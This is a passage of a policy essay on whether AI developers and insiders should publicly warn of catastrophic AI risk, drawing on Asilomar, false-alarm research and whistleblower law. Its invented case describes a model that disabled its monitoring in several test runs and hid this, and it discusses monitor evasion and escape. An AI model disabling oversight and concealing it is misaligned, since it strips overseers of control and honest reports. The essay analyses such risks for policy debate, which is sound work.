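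Even a shutdown proves only that the company's leaders are frightened, and they could be wrong. If the company was losing money or falling behind, many people would also mistake the shutdown for a flattering excuse for failure. The signal would be clearest from a company with a strong business and a lead over its rivals, but that company would also lose the most by shutting down.

### The Berg letter of 1974

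Molecular biologists once combined a public warning with a halt to their own work. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that another scientist, Robert Pollack, feared that tumour genes might get into E. coli, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he paused the work.

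By the summer of 1973, other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into E. coli, using a much easier method. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. The following July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The 11 signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to set up a committee on the hazards, and called for an international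 meeting early the next year.

The scientists who called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were not acting as a last resort, since no government had ignored them. They also had no proof of danger, and wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists objected, but everyone is thought to have complied. Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that nobody enforced the moratorium.

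In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that the research could resume under strict rules. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that required airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers for the riskiest permitted work. Some experiments had to use bacteria weakened so that about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

The feared diseases never appeared. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that after millions of experiments nobody had documented a hazard to public health, and that most of the work no longer needed regulating. The letter is good evidence that a warning can lead to a pause, but not that such a pause would prevent a disaster. Because the signatories had claimed only that there might be a danger, they could relax the rules as evidence came in without retracting the warning.

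### Why the biologists succeeded

Looking back, Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, gave most of the credit to public trust. The scientists raising the alarm were doing the experiments themselves and "had every incentive to be left free" to continue. This is the logic of costly signals, although they gave up fairly little. They paused a narrow set of experiments for a matter of months, and wouldn't fall behind if their competitors did the same. According to Grace, they kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it.

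They had other advantages too. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees thought the field's small size made agreement easier. Many participants wanted to avoid government regulation. On the last evening at Asilomar, a law professor explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt anyone, which frightened the participants into producing recommendations the next day. When the NIH later made its guidelines a condition of funding, most researchers had little choice but to follow them.

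Several of the scientists noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack, who had challenged Berg, told an interviewer that he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. An AI company's leaders have their own work at stake whenever they assess their company's model.

The pause also led to about five years of recriminations, with angry town meetings, proposed laws and attempts to stop the research in court, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the NIH's director at the time. In 1977, as the magazine Distillations recounts, Berg told an interviewer that the decision to pause had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to make it again.

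### Money, numbers and rival states

Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work on later controversies, partly because many of them involved economic self-interest. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that a few weeks before the 1975 conference Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and another university had secretly sought to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. AI companies face that suspicion from the start, since everyone knows how much money is involved. But a company that gave up a fortune would send a more convincing signal than the scientists did by giving up six months of experiments.

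Cobb argues that once large financial interests are involved, it is too late to do much to restrict a technology, including AI. That may be too pessimistic. Grace found that biotechnology companies, which did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, followed them more rigorously than most universities because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. But the guidelines let companies keep making products, and nobody has shown that companies would cooperate as readily with a rule that stopped their main business.

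There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, few enough for their leaders to meet in one room. But they answer to different investors, and no single funder can withdraw its money from all of them, whereas the NIH could withdraw its money from most American biologists.

Rivalry between states is the hardest difference to overcome. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. "We focused on the science," Berg said later (quoted in Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*). His colleague David Baltimore admitted that they had believed, somewhat naively, that everyone was honouring the treaty against such weapons. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. The claim that everyone observed the moratorium can therefore apply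 only to laboratories that other scientists could see. Governments want advanced AI for military purposes, so a pause in AI would need some way of checking on secret laboratories.

An AI version of the Berg letter would probably have to be narrower than a shutdown. Senior researchers at several frontier developers could name one or two kinds of work, such as letting models train their successors without human review, then stop that work themselves and ask everyone else to stop until a conference six months later. In the invented case, the company could halt its own model and ask its rival to suspend work on its own version until the same evaluator had tested both. A limited pause would be weaker evidence of sincerity than closing the company, but a board is far more likely to agree to it.

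### What a careful company loses by stopping

The usual reply is that if the developer most worried about safety stops, its customers and researchers may go to less careful rivals. This was much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause. The company would also lose access to the newest models, which its safety team needs to study, and officials might stop asking for its advice.

Some people who share the fear of catastrophe go further and advise a careful company to advance as fast as it can for now. They think that today's extreme risks are low compared with those to come, and that few politicians are ready to slow anyone down. They also think that staying in front gives the company money, influence, persuasive demonstrations of danger and capable AI to help with safety research. On this view, the company should consider stopping once AI is greatly speeding up AI research.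 If a pause that binds everyone is possible then, the company should always choose it. If not, and the company is about to fall hopelessly behind, it should give up its place and put all its resources into safety and persuasion, since it will soon lose its influence anyway.

Supporters of a shutdown answer that companies' safety research is doing little to reduce the chance of an AI takeover, so the world would lose little if a company closed. A company could also stop building new models but stay open, and spend its whole budget on safety research and international agreements until the money ran out. Its researchers could study existing models, and it could negotiate access to other companies' newer ones. Supporters also argue that if every developer says stopping is pointless because the others will continue, nobody will find out whether the others would stop too.

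The critics probably underestimate what the company would lose by stopping. A rival has little reason to share its best model with a former competitor that is campaigning to shut it down. A company that closes also can't easily reopen, whereas one that carries on can still stop next year. But stopping later is useful only if the company recognises the right moment, and Anthropic has told investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Each year the company also gains more shareholders, customers and staff who would lose something if it stopped. A company gives up nothing by saying it will stop later if it doesn't say what would make it stop.

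### Speaking before the last resort

Some people think that insiders who already believe the AI race is reckless should say so now rather than wait for a last resort. They argue that the first unmistakable evidence that AI has escaped human control might be the catastrophe itself.

A 2025 call for safety researchers to take a public stance applies this to people who join AI companies to make AI safer. Many of them privately think a ban on AI as capable as humans would be better than the present race. The call asks them to say so publicly, and asks those with influence to make sure their companies don't punish anyone for it. If they keep quiet, officials may assume that experts inside the companies are content. Each researcher may also assume that colleagues would never support a halt, even if most would.

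Unlike the shutdown argument, a duty to warn does not require anyone to stop. A researcher can consistently want everyone to stop and still think it is better to carry on if the others do. The United States similarly kept its nuclear weapons while negotiating with the Soviet Union to reduce both sides' arsenals. A company could take the same position by saying publicly that it is building something that could cause human extinction, explaining why it feels it must, and listing the observations that would make it stop. Outsiders could then check whether its reasons still held. But if only one company did this, customers might prefer a competitor that admitted no such danger.

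### Why some researchers decline

The call prompted a long online discussion, in which people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave their views. Several said they supported a ban or a moratorium. One Anthropic researcher thought that halting AI progress worldwide for decades would probably be better than the present course, but still worked on making models more capable because it seemed valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence.

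Others declined to advocate a ban, for several reasons:

- Governments are unlikely to adopt a ban, and would probably carry it out badly if they did.
- Safety may not be so difficult that present approaches are hopeless.
- A pause would do more good later, when there is better evidence of danger and AI can help with safety research. Calling for one now could use up political support and look like crying wolf.
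- A ban would deprive people of AI's benefits. Computing power would also pile up in the meantime, so progress could be very sudden when the ban ended.
- Most safety researchers are unknown to the public, so a statement would either go unnoticed or annoy the senior colleagues they hope to influence.

The first four are disagreements about policy, and nobody should have to advocate a policy they think is bad. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an essay on MIRI's campaign to halt AI development, likewise says there is almost no chance that humanity will give up such a prize. It adds that when worried experts publicly contradict each other, they give everyone else an excuse to ignore them all.

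The fifth reason is more troubling because it could keep people quiet about what they believe. A researcher thought that arguing loudly inside the company would achieve more at less risk. The researcher also doubted that even 50 employees, out of thousands, would publicly call for everyone to stop, or that they would persuade anyone whom famous scientists had not. Critics replied that officials pay special attention to what insiders say about their own companies, and that a researcher can say "I would support an international halt" without campaigning for one. If a company fired people for saying so, the news would probably reach more people than the original statements.

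The call also asks people outside the companies to be deeply sceptical of researchers who join without speaking out. One participant feared that this norm would push people into statements more extreme than their real views. That would defeat much of the purpose, because employees who weren't worried would also have a reason to sign, and officials would learn less from each signature.

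## The case against public alarms: weak evidence, self-interest and false alarms

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and announced that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, he drew angry replies. Some critics thought he had frightened the public without offering any proof. Others thought the danger was imaginary, or suspected that AI companies profit from the fear. These complaints bear on an obligation to warn, which could do more harm than good if it led to dozens of vague or self-serving alarms. Even honest and careful people will sometimes warn of a catastrophe that was never coming, so anyone who favours an obligation also has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

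### Warnings without proof or a remedy

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear." She wanted proof of specific negligence so that people could correct it, and she expected generalities to produce "terrible policy." Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he had revealed nothing new about their practices. Forlini (2026), who quotes them both in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, adds that Coxon posted no emails or screenshots and didn't name a project to shut down, a leader who should resign or a law to pass. When a friend who covers arts and culture asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse," she found nothing in his post to pass on, because he addressed his main appeal to other AI researchers.

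Journalists had made this complaint before. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, published a letter when he resigned in February 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* described it as expressing deep concern for "something".

Krietzberg has a point about whistleblowing, which usually means reporting wrongdoing. But a company can follow every rule and still build something dangerous, so a warning can be useful without accusing anyone of misconduct. Coxon didn't claim to be revealing secrets. He mainly added an insider's assurance that the companies' chief executives mean what they say in public. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he told Time that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", given those public statements.

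Demanding emails and screenshots is also harsh on a former employee, who could be sued for publishing them. A company can publish most of its own test results. The objection is therefore much stronger against a vague alarm from a company than against one from someone who has just left.

It seems fair to ask both to suggest a remedy, though perhaps not a complete one. Someone who smells gas should at least tell people to leave the building, even without knowing how to mend the pipe. The tester in the invented case could ask for an outside evaluator to rerun her tests within a week, though she might have no views on federal legislation.

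Forlini sees some value in Coxon's post despite its lack of detail. She credits him with giving up his shares, and suggests a vague statement may make it easier for his colleagues to speak, because they won't feel they have to prove everything first. But she thinks a more specific post might already have changed something.

### Warnings that rest on speculation

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, rejects the forecast itself. He thinks people who fear AI are really talking about agents built on large language models. In such an agent, an ordinary program sends the model a description of its goal and situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, and repeats. Newport doesn't believe these agents can become superintelligent on their own. He blames the recent trouble on a narrow class of agents that have hacking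 tools, few safety checks and models without guardrails, and run unsupervised for long periods.

But Newport also writes that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm", and he wants companies to stop building the dangerous kind of agent. He believes this would have almost no effect on their revenue, which seems optimistic, since many customers want agents that can finish long jobs unsupervised. His argument counts against alarms about superintelligence, but he might well support a warning that described what an agent did last week and asked companies to stop running agents that way.

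Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, questions whether today's systems will lead to the ones people fear. He says there is no proof that AI will improve itself too fast for anyone to monitor or control, as Coxon and others expect. He expects self-improvement to be "lossy", because AI is superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics, but much weaker at intuition and creativity, and because people and organisations will still slow the work down. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously.

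Lambert is right that nobody has proof, and nobody is likely to have it before the event, but there is some evidence for the forecast. One of his readers replied that the attack on Hugging Face had already shown a substantial risk of losing control, without any self-improvement. Since then, Anthropic has told investors that it has met its threshold for AI accelerating AI research. Neither shows that extinction is likely. But a company could now base a warning on what it has measured and keep its forecast clearly separate, so that a sceptic like Lambert could accept the measurements and dispute the rest.

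### Valuations and regulatory capture

Other critics doubt the speakers' motives. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which could help it sell shares. Its warnings might also frighten a government into passing rules that a rich company can afford to follow but a start-up can't. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry's dominant firms shape regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

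The charge about share prices doesn't apply to Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he left before any of his equity vested.

It's also unclear whether fear is good for business. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei in August for feeding the public's hostility to AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centres. If Baker is right, alarms are poor advertising, though a company could conceivably impress its shareholders while alienating everyone else.

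The charge of regulatory capture is easier to judge one proposal at a time. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage, such as by exempting companies below a certain revenue. California's SB 53 partly does this, as some of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

Sacks objected that any federal regulator would become "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval while China went ahead without such constraints. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China's laws on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. Kahn accepts that big restaurant chains probably find it easier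 to comply with food safety rules, but a rule can favour large firms somewhat and still be worth having.

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding a government approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This is a fair challenge to the sincerity of any company that claims to want a slower pace. But antitrust law often forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so two companies that wanted to slow down together would have an innocent reason to ask for a waiver.

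Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Lambert saw signs of planned publicity, such as an exclusive story for the Wall Street Journal, but no conspiracy. He thought nobody involved had expected the post to spread so far.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* asked readers for "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei's motives, which seems about right. Motives should affect how far people trust a speaker's word, but they matter much less once the evidence is public. Sacks is a technology investor, but that is no reason to dismiss his arguments. A company could make its warning more credible by asking only for measures that would burden it at least as much as they burden its rivals.

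### How sure someone should be before warning

Suppose the speaker is honest and the evidence is public. The alarm could still be mistaken, and it could still frighten people into bad decisions. In September, Sacks told CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that he thought the fear of AI was "becoming a panic." How confident someone should be before risking a panic depends on the cost of each kind of mistake, and a simple formula makes the trade-off explicit. Let

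- *p* be the chance that the danger is real;
- *L* be the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- *a* be the amount by which an alarm cuts the chance of catastrophe when the danger is real;
- *F* be the cost of a false alarm.

If the danger is real, an alarm prevents an average loss of *aL*. If it isn't, the alarm costs *F*. The chance of the first case is *p* and the chance of the second is 1 − *p*, so warning pays when

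*p* × *aL* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *aL*) > *F*, and therefore

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *aL*).

Now take some invented numbers. Let the catastrophe cost 1,000 units and a false alarm cost 10, and suppose that an alarm would cut the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, so *a* is 0.05. Then *aL* is 50, and warning pays if the chance of real danger exceeds 10/60, or about 17%. If an earlier false alarm has made people half as responsive, *aL* falls to 25 and the bar rises to 10/35, or about 29%. Other changes move it too:

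| Situation | *F* | *aL* | Warning pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| An earlier false alarm has halved *a* | 10 | 25 | 29% |
| A milder request halves the cost of being wrong | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| The loss is ten times larger | 10 | 500 | 2% |

The last row should worry both sides. Someone who thinks extinction is almost infinitely bad can make *L* so large that the slightest suspicion justifies an alarm. But if companies always warned at a probability of 2%, about 49 in 50 of their alarms would be false, and people would soon stop listening. Anyone who uses a very large *L* therefore has to account for how each false alarm may reduce *a* for the next.

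### What the formula leaves out

People may panic or lose money even when the danger is real, but the formula includes such harm only for false alarms. If the alarm in the starting case does 10 units of harm whether or not it is right, it is worthwhile only when 50*p* is more than 10, which raises the minimum probability from 17% to 20%.

*F* should also include the damage a false alarm does to later warnings. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a real danger will follow a false alarm, and that people will then be half as responsive to a warning about it. The expected loss is 20% of 25, or 5 units, which raises *F* from 10 to 15 and the bar to about 23%. Lambert similarly thinks the September episode made moderate positions harder to hold, because people who want faster progress can now dismiss any concern about safety as the delusion of "doomers". On this view, one extreme warning can make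 people less willing to listen to a warning about cyberattacks.

The calculation also leaves out the company's own costs. Suppose the leaders in the invented case think a mistaken alarm would cost their shareholders another 90 units. If they count this fully, *F* becomes 100 and they will stay silent until they are 67% sure, even though the rest of the world would want a warning at 17%. An obligation is partly meant to make them use the lower threshold.

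The formula also compares only warning now with never warning. Often there is a better option, such as waiting a week while an evaluator looks for a bug. Waiting is probably worth it with four months left, but probably not with ten days left. And if an alarm would lead rivals to speed up, *a* could even be negative, and then no level of confidence would justify raising the alarm.

The hardest problem is finding values for *p* and *a*. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% can't simply serve as *p*, because an alarm usually concerns one particular danger. Evidence for *a* is even scarcer, because nobody has ever raised an alarm like the one in the invented case. The best evidence on how people react to false alarms comes from other kinds of danger.

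### Tornado warnings and crying wolf

With a threshold of 17%, an alarm that only just met it would be false five times out of six. American tornado warnings are not much more reliable, since about three-quarters of them are false alarms. Researchers can therefore use them to study whether people stop responding.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. They tried to hold everything else constant, including the strength of the tornado and how much notice people had. They found that expected deaths were between 12% and 29% higher, and expected injuries between 14% and 32% higher, in areas where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They also estimated that a fall in the national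 false alarm rate over the period had reduced deaths by between 4% and 11%.

Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes, or fewer to avoid false alarms. But they counted deaths and injuries, and didn't observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

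In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of counties with recent tornado warnings, within a month of each event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but they didn't seem to know that they had more false alarms. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only one or two out of ten, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result, and it is hard to explain how false alarms could change people's behaviour without changing their beliefs about how common false alarms are.

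*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who *believed* that false alarms were common were more likely to act. The study may have had trouble detecting an effect because false alarms were very common in almost all the areas it covered. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of warnings were false, and around 30% of respondents lived in counties where all of them were.

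So false alarms may well cost lives, but the effect is uncertain and not so large that people stop listening to warnings altogether. Lim and colleagues also cite research in which tornadoes that forecasters missed lowered trust in the weather service, as false alarms did. An AI company that gave no warning before a disaster would presumably lose the public's trust too.

False alarms about AI could do more damage than false tornado warnings. People can respond to a tornado warning by spending half an hour in the basement, and they know tornadoes exist because they have seen the wreckage. Responding to an AI alarm might require a government to halt an industry because of something that has never happened. AI alarms would also be rare, so one mistake could determine how the public sees all of them.

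### A missile that wasn't coming and a flu that didn't spread

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent it during an exercise. People hid in bathtubs and storm drains, and said goodbye to their families. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction by phone, partly because it had never prepared one.

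Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed tweets about the alert. At first, people mostly tried to find out whether it was true. Once they knew it was false, many denounced the authorities or said they no longer trusted them, and some complained that they hadn't known what to do. Forlini's friend had the same complaint about AI. A prepared correction could have spared people in Hawaii most of those 38 minutes, though the incident doesn't show whether they would ignore another alert.

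The swine flu campaign of 1976 is closer to an AI alarm, because experts had some evidence and asked for a costly response. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

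Here the response did more harm than the fear. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair at the government's request, criticised experts for being too confident in theories based on little evidence. They also thought officials had decided too much too early. The government could have made the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread before injecting anybody. That would have been expensive, but it would have kept mass vaccination possible without harming anyone if the virus disappeared.

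Ford's advisers weren't foolish to worry. If they had thought there was even a one-in-ten chance of another 1918, making a vaccine would have been an easy decision. Although people tend to judge a warning by what happened afterwards, many seem to understand that a reasonable warning can turn out to be false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described an event that had failed to happen as predicted, often adding that there had been good reason to warn. Another 35% described a warning with no just cause, and some of them suspected forecasters of lying. A company that raised a false alarm would want the public to believe it had good reason to warn.

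### GPT-2

Critics of AI companies often accuse them of having already raised false alarms. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and journalists wrote headlines describing the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

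This wasn't a false alarm as defined here, because OpenAI never said that a catastrophe was imminent. It described the staged release as an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The precaution also did little harm. Researchers had to wait nine months for a model that soon became obsolete, and two computer science graduates had published their own version by August anyway. In the meantime, OpenAI's partners studied how well people and software could recognise the model's writing.

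Much of what OpenAI feared did come true a few years later, when far better models made fake text common and easy to produce. Its warning was arguably early rather than wrong, but people can't tell an early warning from a wrong one until the danger arrives. The episode still did some damage, because many people remember it as a company calling a harmless program too dangerous to release and forget OpenAI's careful wording. Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time, so his critics can claim that he has raised a false alarm before. A company that raised a full public alarm by mistake should expect much more damage than this modest precaution caused.

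### The cost of staying calm

People can also fail to react to a real danger, especially when others are watching. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. According to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

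If each student in a group of three had behaved as students did alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is large. Each student was apparently trying to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

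Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, uses the experiment to explain what a fire alarm is for. He points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm bell, and says he can't remember an alarm that turned out to be for a real fire. People still leave when the bell rings, because everyone learns at once that it's socially acceptable to go. They hesitate over smoke mainly because they fear looking foolish.

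He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no such bell. No single event will make everyone agree that it's time to act, so people who say they will worry when the signs are clear may wait forever. The record partly supports him. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, many people had suggested that AGI would be close once AI could beat people at chess or Go, pass a Turing test or create art. AI has now done all of these things, and there is still no general agreement that it's time to act.

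Yudkowsky also argued that important technologies often seem decades away, even to scientists, just five years before they appear. One reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* replied on the website MetaFilter that AI had the opposite problem: it had been "ten years away for much longer than I have been alive." That reply was reasonable in 2017 but is much weaker now. The reader was still right that a history of failed predictions makes people slower to believe the next one.

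If Yudkowsky is right, an alarm can be valuable even when it adds no evidence. In the invented case, several officials may privately find the briefing alarming but wait for a colleague to react first, and the tester and her colleagues may be doing the same. A public statement from the company would let all of them act without feeling foolish, so *a* in the formula could be larger than the new evidence alone would make it. This is also the best reply to Lorenz and Krietzberg, because even if Coxon told the public nothing new about either company, the warning could still make it easier for others to say what they thought.

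The comparison has limits, however. Another reader of the essay noted that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Nobody has practised responding to an alarm about AI. Leaving a building also takes only a few minutes, so people can tolerate many false alarms. Even so, repeated false alarms lead some people to stop responding, and a third reader admitted to normally ignoring fire alarms.

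### Making mistakes less costly

A company can't avoid all false alarms without staying silent about some real dangers. But it can take several steps to make false alarms less harmful, and these would also answer many of the critics' complaints.

A company can state a probability in its warning. If it announces that its model *will* escape and nothing happens, it was wrong. If it puts the chance at 20%, it can fairly say afterwards that it expected nothing to happen four times out of five. Officials can also compare the figure with their own threshold for acting, which may differ from the company's. Lim and colleagues mention a similar argument about weather forecasts, that a flat warning contains a hidden assumption about how many false alarms people will tolerate, whereas a probability lets them decide how many to accept. Companies could abuse this by always saying 20%, so outsiders would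 need some way to check their record.

Dated predictions give people a way to test a company's judgement. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use the answer, but a company can predict smaller things that should happen first if its fears are justified. It might give an 80% chance that, by March, models of a given strength will evade a standard monitor in more than half of test runs. If a dozen such predictions come true about as often as the company expected, people have a reason to trust its judgement about larger dangers. If they mostly fail, the company should lower its estimate of those dangers and say so publicly. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly suggested asking AI researchers what sign would serve as their personal fire alarm, and another added that they should say how much notice it would give. Researchers who had answered would find it harder to explain the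 sign away when it appeared.

Publishing the evidence behind an alarm helps people see a false alarm as an honest mistake and lets other experts find the mistake sooner, ideally before anyone acts on it. Sacks has questioned METR's independence, so it would be sensible for at least two evaluators with different funders to check the results.

The company should also ask first for a measure that is easy to undo. This is the main lesson of 1976. A reversible measure reduces *F* in the formula, and halving *F* lowers the bar from 17% to 9%. A two-month suspension of one kind of training would be expensive, but far less so than a permanent ban adopted in a panic.

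In the invented case, the company might warn that the model disabled its monitoring in 18 of 90 test runs and hid this each time. The company would put the chance of an escape within four months at 25%, and ask governments to suspend work on models of similar strength for 60 days while two evaluators repeat the tests. It would also say when the evaluators will publish their results. Before sending the warning, it would draft a correction to issue if the evaluators traced the behavior to a bug.

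## Whether the law protects someone who warns the public

Suppose the tester in the invented case stops waiting and posts online that her employer's unreleased model disabled its monitoring in 18 of 90 test runs and hid this each time. She adds that she thinks the model could escape within four months. The company fires her the next morning. Whether she can get her job back, or any compensation, depends heavily on where she works, and in most of the United States she would probably get neither.

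American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't specifically forbid. The First Amendment wouldn't help her, because it restrains governments, not private companies. She would need a whistleblower statute, and most of these protect people who report illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. Laws protecting private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. A company may break no law by building a model that could escape human control, so her warning could be accurate and important without revealing anything illegal.

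Legislators can fix this by protecting warnings about lawful dangers, as New York and the United Kingdom do, or by making the dangerous conduct illegal, which is closer to the European Union's approach. But the tester may still be unprotected because she warned the public. Even the statutes that cover lawful dangers often protect only people who tell a manager or an official.

### California's SB 53

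The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has protected some AI workers since January 2026. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who came across the same results while fixing a server might not. The definition doesn't mention contractors.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe her information shows either that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for frontier developers or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The act's high bar for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, applies here too. The tester's fear fits the act's definition of that risk, because a model evading its developer's control is one of the listed causes.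 She doesn't have to prove that she is right. But the danger must come from her own employer's activities, so the law wouldn't cover a warning about the rival's model.

SB 53 protects her if she tells the state's attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over her, or other covered employees with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect her if she tells journalists, outside evaluators or the public. The company may not punish her for telling the attorney general, or make her sign a contract that prevents her from doing so, but SB 53 doesn't stop it from punishing her for the post.

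Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. To make an internal report, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists. The company must send her monthly updates on its investigation and, at least once a quarter, share reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. On a quarterly schedule, the directors might not see the tester's report until three of her four months had passed.

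If the company punishes her for a protected report, she can sue. She has to show that the report probably contributed to its decision, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can temporarily block the retaliation, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. The act's civil penalties of up to $1 million cover failures such as not reporting an incident, but not retaliation.

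Under these rules, the order of events matters. If the tester had told the attorney general the day before she posted, the company would have to show that it would have dismissed her for the post even if she had not made that report. The company might well succeed, but she would at least have a case, and her lawyers could ask to see what her managers wrote to each other that night.

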